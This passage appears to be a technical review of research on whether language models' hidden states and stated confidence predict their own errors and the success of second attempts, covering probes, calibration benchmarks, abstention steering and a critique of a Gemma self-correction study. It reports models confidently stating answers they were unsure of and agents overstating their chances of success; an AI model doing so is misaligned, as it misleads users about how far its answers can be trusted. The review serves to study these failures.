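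In another test, Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and used facts about the question, such as its topic and official difficulty level, to predict whether two small models would succeed. Adding 15 measurements of the model's first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 17 test problems, though, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

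These results make it harder to interpret the high scores for partial solutions. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* used 86 questions with three answers each, and for most questions the answers were either all right or all wrong. The mathematics test for Gnosis mixes problems from competitions of quite different difficulty, and none of the other detectors in the comparison works from the question alone. Some of Gnosis's 0.95 score probably reflects question difficulty, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

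The best evidence that hidden states reveal more than a question's difficulty comes from Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin's has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. He gave it artificial logic questions and trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. This precaution matters because in an earlier version of the test he cut each text just before the line with the final answer, and later found that 56% of the texts had already stated the correct conclusion.

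The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 on the first set of questions, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and compared the probe with a stronger baseline, which combined those probabilities with facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it requires. The baseline reached 0.681, the probe 0.683 and the two together 0.734. The increase of 0.053 over the baseline was not statistically clear.

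But when Kirin compared one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64–83%). Difficulty is identical within each pair, so it cannot explain this. The probe may be detecting haste. In most pairs the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner, and in the remaining pairs the probe did no better than chance. On GSM8K the same comparison gave 53%, which is compatible with chance.

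A question's difficulty helps predict whether another attempt would succeed, even though it does little to identify which attempt is wrong. In the invented example, a second try has a 90% chance of correcting the one wrong answer to the easy question, but only a 10% chance of correcting a wrong answer to the hard one. Ideally, a model would have one signal about the attempt, to notice the error, and another about the question, to decide whether to try again. Most probes of correctness mix the two. Predicting whether a second attempt will succeed requires probes trained on the outcomes of second attempts.

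### Another model's hidden states

People can usually tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what the term would mean for a language model. The paper also explains why models' reports about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, don't come from such access. The reports follow the style of the text the model has written rather than the actual setting, and a different model given the same text can judge the temperature just as well.

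Researchers can run the same check for correctness by training a probe on a different model's hidden states and testing whether it predicts the first model's errors equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Across all test questions, a model's own states had no reliable advantage over another model's. Gemma's states predicted Gemma's success slightly better than the other models' states did, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so they may represent questions better in general.

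Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison hides something. The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions, in the sense that both were right or both wrong. Suppose Llama's hidden states show that Llama remembers a fact. Qwen usually remembers it too, so a probe on Llama's states can predict Qwen's success without any information about Qwen. To remove this shortcut, the researchers proceeded as follows, here with Qwen as the model to predict:

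1. Put the same questions to Qwen and Llama, and record which answers are right.
2. Save both models' hidden states at the end of each question, before either answers.
3. Train one probe on Qwen's states and another on Llama's, both to predict whether Qwen is right, using all the training questions.
4. From the test questions, keep only those that one model got right and the other got wrong.
5. Compare the two probes on these questions without training them again.

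Retraining the probe on the selected questions would invalidate the test. In that set, Qwen is right on exactly the questions where Llama is wrong, so a probe could detect whether Llama is right and predict the opposite for Qwen.

On factual questions, the probe on the model's own states now won in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The paper reports an advantage of about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states closed. The difference in AUROC is small. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3 32B as a possible outside source, the average advantage for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034. The largest, for Gemma on trivia, was 6.8% of the remaining distance, which implies that AUROC rose from about 0.50 to about 0.53. The best single layer gave advantages of up to 0.081, but predictions on questions where the models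 differ were still weak.

Even this small gap may overstate how much a model's own states add. On the selected questions, any sign in Llama's states that Llama will succeed is misleading about Qwen, which could partly explain why the probe on Llama's states does worse. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret, but the result still supports the idea that models have private information about what they remember, since otherwise Llama's states would contain no misleading sign.

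In mathematics, a model's own hidden states had no advantage over an outside model's at any layer. Probes on the two sets of states did about equally well on one dataset, and those on the outside model's states often did better on the other. On factual questions, the model's own states did have an advantage, which grew from the middle layers onwards, where models retrieve stored facts. This difference makes sense if models have stored different facts but roughly the same mathematics problems are hard for all of them.

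On factual questions, much of the signal comes from the names in the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probe kept 54–75% of its advantage over chance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K, a set of word problems like those in GSM8K, its accuracy fell to chance, as expected, since a phrase like "savings account" doesn't indicate how many steps a problem takes. This fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that hidden states mainly reflect recall.

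*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which models were trained to predict how they would behave if a prompt were different. Llama 3.1 8B predicted its own behavior no better than Qwen3 8B did after training on the same data about Llama, and Qwen likewise had no advantage over Llama in predicting Qwen. According to the paper, earlier studies of this kind had conflicting results. The evidence that models have private information about correctness is therefore currently limited mainly to a small effect for factual questions.

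### What the output already shows

An observer without access to a model's hidden states can often still see the question, the answer, the probability of each token, and how well several samples agree. A hidden-state probe that scores 0.90 is less impressive if a predictor using only these signals already scores 0.89.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to error detection on two computer security tasks. In the first, a model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to supply its official identifier. The researchers counted a response as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The second task used multiple-choice questions. The researchers built five groups of signals from the output and the prompt: which answer the model gave, its form, its wording, the token probabilities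 together with agreement across samples, and the wording of the prompt. One classifier scored each group, and another combined the five scores. They then added a sixth score from the hidden states and measured the rise in AUROC.

| Model and task | Output signals | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
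| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states alone predict errors best in the task where they add the least to other predictors. In that task, the identifier alone predicts Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same invented identifiers can appear in both the training and the test data, so little room is left for improvement. As a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, the four gains are more similar, at about 14% to 24%.

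The gain in the last row also depends on how much of the output the baseline includes. Llama often explained its choice, but the original baseline contained only the option it had chosen. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Still, a probe that adds little accuracy may be worth having, because collecting all these output signals takes several samples per question, whereas hidden states are available after one.

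A model's output can contain information about whether an answer is right that the usual way of reading it discards. Suppose a model judges whether statements are true and answers "yes" to nearly all of them. It may still lean towards "yes" much more strongly for true statements than for false ones. Raising the cutoff for "yes" would then correct most of its mistakes without any access to hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that shifting the cutoff accounts for most of the apparent hidden knowledge in its tests. The gap that no adjustment of the output could recover was only 0.008 to 0.076 AUROC.

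This could well explain why Gemma 3 27B confirmed many wrong answers when Kumaran and colleagues asked it to check them. It is a poorer explanation for the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because they compared answers to the same question, and moving a cutoff doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher.

In long reasoning, the visible text can contain much of the same information as the hidden states. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, to predict success from the same 48 tokens as his probe. It scored 0.770 on the first set of questions, compared with 0.758 for the probe. On the second set, both DeBERTa and a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies ranked pairs of answers to the same question about as well as the probe.

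The match was not perfect. Some responses contain several final answers, and when Kirin relabelled the first set by the earliest answer, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe rose slightly to 0.777. A second text reader, based on Qwen2.5 1.5B, reached only 0.552 even with the original labels. The hidden states were therefore more dependable than the text, although a good enough text reader could sometimes predict correctness without them.

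### Does the model use the signal?

A successful probe leaves this open. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answers change.

Kirin tried several ways of using his signal to improve answers, and none worked. He steered the hidden states along directions taken from probes, branched the computation from slightly altered states, gave extra loops to questions that the probe marked as hard, and trained a small add-on to respond to a direction. The probe did help screen finished answers. When the model withheld the 30% with the lowest scores, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 percentage points. Kirin tried only these methods, and only on one family of small models. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, steering did correct some errors.

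The evidence that models act on a signal is stronger when they decline to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models occasionally wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. The hidden states before these replies lay further towards the wrong end of the direction than those before ordinary wrong answers. This is only a correlation, but the researchers cite earlier work in which Ferrando and colleagues found directions in small Gemma models related to whether the model recognises a name. Changing the hidden states along these directions changed whether the model refused to answer.

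So models probably use some of what probes detect, at least to decide whether a subject is familiar. This would help with the obscure television station, where the model could decline to answer or look it up. It would help much less with Barack Obama's birthplace, because his name is familiar.

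## How well models report their own confidence

People who use a language model usually can't see its hidden states, but they can ask it how sure it is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Kadavath and colleagues had models assess whether a proposed answer was correct. Later studies often ask for a number from 0 to 100, or for a phrase such as "almost certain". Such requests also work with models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities.

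How useful the reply is depends on three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

| Ability | What a model with this ability does | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Gives right answers more confidence than wrong ones | AUROC |
| Calibration | Is right 70% of the time when it states 70% | Expected calibration error or the Brier score |
| Acting on confidence | Declines, checks or asks when its confidence is low | Offer a way to abstain and see whether confidence predicts its use; alter the confidence and see whether abstention changes |

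A model may state accurate probabilities and still answer every question. Another may abstain whenever its confidence is low, even though its confidence barely predicts whether its answers are right.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

When a model writes "70%", it may have worked out the number only when asked, from the question and answer, or it may have already assessed the answer as soon as the answer was complete. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested both explanations, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The line break is a token with its own hidden states, which cannot reflect the request for a rating because it comes later in the prompt.

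To find out whether the line break already holds an assessment, the researchers used a method called activation patching on answers that the model had rated highly:

1. Run the model normally and save its hidden states.
2. Run it again, but replace the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other questions. The model can no longer assess its answer, and the rating drops to the lowest level.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but restore the saved hidden state at one token and one layer.
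4. Measure how much of the original rating returns.

Restoring the line break brought back part of the rating, with the largest effect at layer 25 of 62. Restoring the colon brought back nearly all of it, but only from about layer 30 onward. Restoring the token right after the line break had almost no effect. The result for the colon is unsurprising, because the model computes its rating directly from that token. The result for the line break shows that one vector, computed before the request, can partly restore the rating when the answer is unreadable.

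The line break's hidden state seems to contain an assessment of the answer, not just the answer for the model to assess later. Kumaran and colleagues took this state from a question with a low confidence rating and inserted it into a question with a high one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating, which a stored answer could hardly do, since the answer to one question rarely fits another.

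The researchers then traced the route by blocking attention between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect appearing at earlier layers. So the model seems to assess the answer at the line break and pass the result to the colon later. But each intervention left most ratings unchanged, so there are probably other routes.

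The model's confidence rating seems to come from a separate assessment rather than from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Six measures of these probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, whereas the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Altering the hidden state just before the answer, from which the model computes the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating. A separate assessment would allow a model to produce an answer with high probability and then rate it as doubtful.

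The average token probability separated right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71, so a separate assessment is not necessarily more accurate. Qwen2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small gave broadly similar results for the role of the line break.

### Does low confidence make a model abstain?

A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), looks at what models do with their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match how often the model was right. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

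OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer and to abstain. Abstaining reduced its wrong answers from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but also reduced its right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%.

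To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its hidden states over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 questions where the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting vector could not simply reflect correctness. They then either added the vector to the model's hidden states or subtracted it from them on 500 new questions.

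| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how much confidence the model required before answering. But they measured the change in confidence by comparing the probability of the best real option with that of the abstention option. A model that always picks the most probable option abstains exactly when the abstention option is more probable than the best real option. The supposed cause is therefore almost the same as the outcome, so we can infer little from the 67.1% about what happens earlier in the computation.

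The steering vector also has two possible interpretations. It separates strong from weak preferences for answering over abstaining, so it may represent the model's belief that its answer is right or only its readiness to answer. The experiment shows that a direction inside the model controls abstention, and that steering along it changes how often the model answers far more than how often it is right.

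Models also adjust when told how confident they should be before answering, though not very precisely. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain below a given level of confidence, it abstained more as that level rose, but it was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even if the required level was about 46%. Gemma barely responded until the researchers reworded the instruction.

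### Belief or commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence reflects belief in an answer or readiness to stand by it. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of any later decision. It then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know." Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted this choice and how well it predicted correctness:

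$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across 46 combinations of models, question sets, prompts and rating formats, the gap averaged 0.16. Four of the eight models reason before answering, and their gap was about as large as the others'. For token probabilities, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

Some of this gap could arise automatically. If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below a fixed level, the rating will predict abstention perfectly, even if the rating is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. To test for this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that did not reason, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). This check assumes that token probabilities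 capture most of the evidence about correctness, which is less plausible for reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over the whole reasoning trace.

The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. At the token just after the answer, a probe predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. When a model states 90% confidence, a user therefore learns more about whether it will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is true. Still, every model abstained more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

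### Calibration and abstention in frontier models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models for an answer and a probability on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

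where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.30 if it claims to be certain, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence.

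A score above 0.1875 doesn't prove bad calibration, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy and good ranking. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. A calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was clearly miscalibrated. It was also one of the newest Google models tested. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation.

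AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures abstention more directly. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post on arrowtsx.dev, reports June 2026 rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the same month, reports that Fable 5 gave the most correct answers of all the models tested but ranked 15th at avoiding hallucinations. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't ensure that a model declines when it doesn't know the answer.

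Newer results are better for at least one model. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model had the lowest rate in November among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 45% minimum matters because a model can reach a rate of 0% by never answering. If the updated benchmark defines the rate the same way, a model with 45 right answers out of 100 and a rate of 4.2% would give about two wrong answers and decline the other 53 questions. The rate doesn't show how many of those 53 it would have answered correctly.

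Accuracy alone is even less informative about abstention. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the accuracy part of the same benchmark, but that part doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance.

Developers report mixed results in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score. The simplest explanation is that the newer model answers at lower confidence, not that it has less knowledge.

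A model can also fail to report uncertainty it has detected. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Better training in how to express uncertainty might reduce such errors.

Good calibration on facts may not carry over to research, where answers are harder to check. Anthropic found in a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model overestimated how original minor variations on existing work were.

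### Agents that predict their own success

An agent on a long task has to judge work it hasn't finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always statistically clear. Reviews may do worse because the agent's own account of its work makes the result look convincing. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

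*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports almost the same overconfidence halfway through long tasks. Agents stated 77.05% confidence on average but succeeded 30.77% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.4629, almost exactly the difference between these two numbers. This means stated confidence exceeded the success rate in practically every confidence bin, so agents were overconfident even when they stated low confidence.

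Rescaling could correct much of this overconfidence, but not the poor ranking of runs by early-stage confidence. Confidence at the last step was better calibrated, but by then the agent has done the work and may already have caused damage.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 90% confidence in each, and gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors occur independently, all ten steps will be right in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰). If the errors always occur together in the same runs, all ten will be right in 90% of runs.

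*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining all stages into one score also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. A forecast can look informative because hard tasks fail more often or because runs that are going badly last longer, a problem similar to that of probes that mostly detect a question's difficulty.

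### "Is this right?" and "Could you fix it?"

Nearly all of these tests have a model judge whether its answer is right or its task will succeed. Stated confidence may not be a good predictor of whether the model could fix an error, since in the earlier experiment with Gemma 3 27B, confidence barely predicted which changed answers would be right.

Tests that ask about the chance of repair seem to be much rarer. A forecast of eventual success comes closer than a judgment of the current step, because an agent may still correct its mistakes before the end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses this as its target. At each step *t*, the agent's confidence *c* should match

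$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

where *h* is everything that has happened so far and *Y* is 1 if the agent finally solves the task. An agent that has just introduced a bug but will probably find it should still state a high number. If the number is low, however, the agent may need a fresh start, more information or a different solver, and the forecast doesn't indicate which.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proposes a more direct target, intervention advantage, which is whether doing something different now would change the outcome. Suppose two agents each have a 30% chance of success, and asking the user a question would raise the first agent's chance to 90% but leave the second's at 30%. Both should report the same confidence, but only the first would benefit from asking.

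## Do internal signals predict that a second attempt will succeed?

A model's stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether a second attempt will fix an error, but its hidden states might predict this better. In the most direct test so far, published in April 2026, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B and concluded that, for a given error, a signal inside the model encodes "whether the model has the knowledge to fix it". If they are right, a system could read this signal after each answer and revise only when revision is likely to work.

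### First-order and second-order confidence

The theory behind the experiment comes from research on how people judge their own decisions. Suppose a person watches a cloud of dots and has to say whether it drifts left or right. Fleming and Daw's *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017) models the person's perception of the dots as a noisy number, $X_{act}$. The person answers "right" if $X_{act}$ is above zero and "left" otherwise. Their confidence depends on another number, $X_{conf}$, which could relate to $X_{act}$ in three ways.

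| Model of confidence | Source of $X_{conf}$ | Can the person conclude "I was probably wrong"? |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The same number as $X_{act}$ | No |
| Postdecisional | $X_{act}$ plus evidence that arrives after the decision | Yes |
| Second-order | A separate noisy reading of the dots, partly correlated with $X_{act}$ | Yes |

In the first-order model, evidence that favours "right" also makes the person answer "right", so confidence in a choice between two options never falls below 50%. In the second-order model, $X_{conf}$ may favour "left" after the person has answered "right". The person then judges their own decision much as they would judge somebody else's.

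Kumaran and colleagues treat the probabilities of a language model's answer tokens as the first-order signal. They look for a second-order signal at the line break after the answer, where their earlier work found an assessment that feeds into the model's stated confidence.

They argue that a first-order system cannot conclude that it made an error. This holds for a choice between two options, but not for open questions. A model might give its best answer a probability of 0.2 and spread the rest over fifty others. By the model's own estimate, that answer is probably wrong. A first-order system can therefore detect some errors, but it has no other answer that it considers more likely than the one it gave.

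Gemma's judgments of its own answers seem to come from something other than token probabilities. Among its wrong answers, these probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.53 for predicting whether Gemma would later call the answer correct. Its stated confidence reached 0.70, and a probe on the line break reached 0.96.

These figures count against the first-order model but do not establish the second-order one. A language model keeps computing after its answer is complete, and this extra computation could serve as the late evidence in the postdecisional model. Fleming and Daw distinguish the postdecisional and second-order models by whether making a choice itself affects confidence. It does so only in the second-order model, because the choice carries information about the evidence behind it. In an experiment they cite, people judged whether a word solved an anagram, and their confidence separated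 right from wrong decisions better when they rated it after deciding than before. Kumaran and colleagues did not run a comparable test on Gemma.

### Answer, verify, answer again

The experiment has three phases:

1. Gemma answers a trivia question in a few words, without explanation, and picks one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. A new prompt shows it the question and its answer, followed by a line break, and asks whether the answer is correct. Gemma replies Y or N.
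3. A third prompt shows it the question, its first answer and its verdict, and asks what it believes the correct answer is.

The researchers recorded the hidden states at the line break in the second phase, which comes before the request to verify.

Gemma used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Its corrections therefore cannot come from a lucky second draw, though such a draw would probably fix the Wallace answer.

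The third prompt contains different text and so produces different probabilities, which means an answer can improve even if the assessment at the line break didn't change which answer the model favours. Kumaran and colleagues' claim that any improvement requires such a change therefore doesn't follow. Suppose a model gives Wallace a probability of 0.45 and Darwin 0.40, so it answers "Wallace" every time. Once the prompt contains a "no" next to Wallace, Darwin is the obvious alternative. Such a correction shows that the right answer was the runner-up, which the model could have used without separately assessing what it knows.

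The third prompt also allows the model to reason, which the first forbids, and the second answers often contained some reasoning. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models dictionary-style definitions and asked for the word. For English words that a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts, asking it to think step by step recovered 31 percentage points more than plain retries with the same number of samples. For Chinese words the advantage was 6 points. Some of Gemma's corrections may likewise come from the chance to reason. Testing this would require letting Gemma answer again at length without seeing its first answer or its verdict, and the Gemma study reports no such condition.

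A revised answer can also score better only because its format is easier for the marking software to read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) offers a method for separating gains in format from gains in content. Format probably matters little for Gemma, since its first answers were short and GPT-4o marked both rounds. GPT-4o agreed with exact text matching on 93.2% of first answers and 83.8% of second answers, which were longer and therefore harder to mark reliably by exact matching.

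### What happened to the wrong answers

Gemma answered 75.5% of the 7,227 questions correctly on the first attempt and 79.2% on the second. It endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, and the gain could have been larger if it had detected more of them.

Gemma changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had rejected and 328 of the roughly 1,220 wrong answers it had called correct. In both groups, 29–34% of the changed answers became right. Gemma's verdict therefore predicted well whether it would revise an answer, but not whether the revision would be right.

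The researchers trained separate probes on the line break's hidden states at layer 30 to predict the verdict, the decision to change the answer and the success of the second attempt. They compared each probe with a combination of overt signals, such as the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the stated confidence and the strength of the verdict (how much more probable Y was than N). The table gives the AUROC.

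| Outcome to predict | Answers included | Overt signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls its answer correct | All | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Model calls its answer correct | 1,764 wrong ones | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Model changes its answer | 1,764 wrong ones | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Second answer is right | 1,764 wrong ones | 0.724 | 0.751 |
| Second answer is right | 856 wrong ones that the model changed | 0.475 | 0.614 |

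Only the last row tests whether a signal predicts a successful repair. The scores in the row above are higher, but a signal can do well there just by predicting which answers the model will change, because a wrong answer has to change to become right.

Among the 856 changed answers, no overt signal did noticeably better than chance. Token probabilities scored 0.518, stated confidence 0.524 and the strength of the verdict 0.531. Combining them scored 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, which can happen when a classifier fits noise in its training data. The probe beat the combined signals by 0.14, but chance is the fairer baseline, and the probe beat it by 0.11.

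This lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 270 successes among the 856 revisions, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.57 to 0.66. But the effect is small. If a third of revisions succeed, and the scores of successes and failures are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.614 means that about 41% of revisions succeed in the higher-scoring half and 26% in the lower-scoring half. A system that must spend compute on every revision could make some use of these scores, but it could not confidently tell whether a particular error is correctable.

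Part of the signal may be visible in the text. As a control, Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier on the words and lengths of the questions and answers. It predicted whether the second answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.585, which they describe as near chance. They do not say whether this figure covers the same 856 answers. If it does, the probe's AUROC is only 0.03 higher than the text classifier's. In a separate test, however, the text features added nothing to the overt signals.

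### Higher scores on other tasks

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, with a different task, and with wrong answers that Gemma had not produced. The probe did better in every case.

| Errors | Changed answers | Revisions that succeeded | Overt signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own, trivia | 856 | About a third | 0.475 | 0.614 |
| Qwen's own, trivia | 741 | 27% | 0.575 | 0.679 |
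| Gemma's own, sentence pairs | 663 | 90% | 0.512 | 0.862 |
| Planted, plausible | 1,444 | 83–89% | 0.637 | 0.859 |
| Planted, related to the topic but clearly wrong | 1,791 | 83–89% | 0.694 | 0.822 |
| Planted, unrelated | 1,915 | 83–89% | 0.706 | 0.813 |

For Qwen, the paper's main text reports 0.774 for the probe and 0.568 for the overt signals. But the 0.774 covers all wrong answers, including those Qwen left unchanged, and on that set the appendix gives 0.719 for the overt signals. The Qwen figures comparable to Gemma's 0.614 for the probe and 0.475 for the overt signals are 0.679 and 0.575. These still support the main result, in a smaller model from a different family. Qwen's probe scores about 0.10 higher than its overt signals, which is close to the margin between Gemma's probe and chance.

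The sentence pairs come from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers analysed the trials in which Gemma started from "neutral", because it hardly ever changed the other two labels. If "neutral" is wrong, only two labels remain, and Gemma picked the right one 90% of the time. The AUROC of 0.862 therefore depends on about 70 failed revisions.

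Having so few options may also make success easier for the probe to predict than in trivia. If Gemma nearly always switches to "contradiction", a probe could predict success by detecting whether the two sentences contradict each other. That would be solving the original task rather than assessing Gemma's ability to correct its answer. The researchers do not report which labels Gemma switched to, so this remains a possibility.

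Another problem is that Gemma was far better at rejecting the planted answers than its own mistakes. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions, and the prompt presented each one to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, but 59% of its own wrong answers on the same set of questions.

Suppose a model sees "Gregor Mendel" as a candidate's answer to the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. If it would have answered "Charles Darwin" anyway, it can reject Mendel and give that answer, but the error it corrects is not its own. Kumaran and colleagues note that Gemma had probably answered most of these questions correctly on its first attempt. After it rejected planted answers, its overall accuracy was 75–83%, close to the 75.5% it achieved by simply answering the full set of questions.

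Predicting success with planted answers therefore mostly means predicting whether Gemma can answer the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that hidden states can be used to predict this before the model answers. Among the overt signals, the strength of the verdict also works reasonably well here, at 0.66–0.71. The researchers describe the overt signals as at or near chance, but that is true only of stated confidence (0.51–0.52).

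Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the scores are higher for planted answers because Gemma changed more of them, which gave the probe a larger and more varied set to work with. But the sentence pairs include fewer changed answers than the main experiment, and their score is just as high. A more likely explanation is that a model's own trivia errors are harder for the probe because they exclude every question the model answered correctly on its first try.

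### Knowledge of the subject or assessment of the answer?

The line break comes after both the question and the answer, so a probe there may detect how well the model knows the subject in general rather than an assessment of the answer it just gave. The signal would still be of some use, because a model that knows more about a subject is presumably more likely to succeed on a second attempt.

As one control, the researchers trained probes on the third token of the question and found no useful signal. That token can reflect only the first few words of the prompt, so this result cannot rule out a signal from the complete question. The last token of the question would be a better control. Kumaran used that position in his later study of confidence and abstention, but not to predict corrections.

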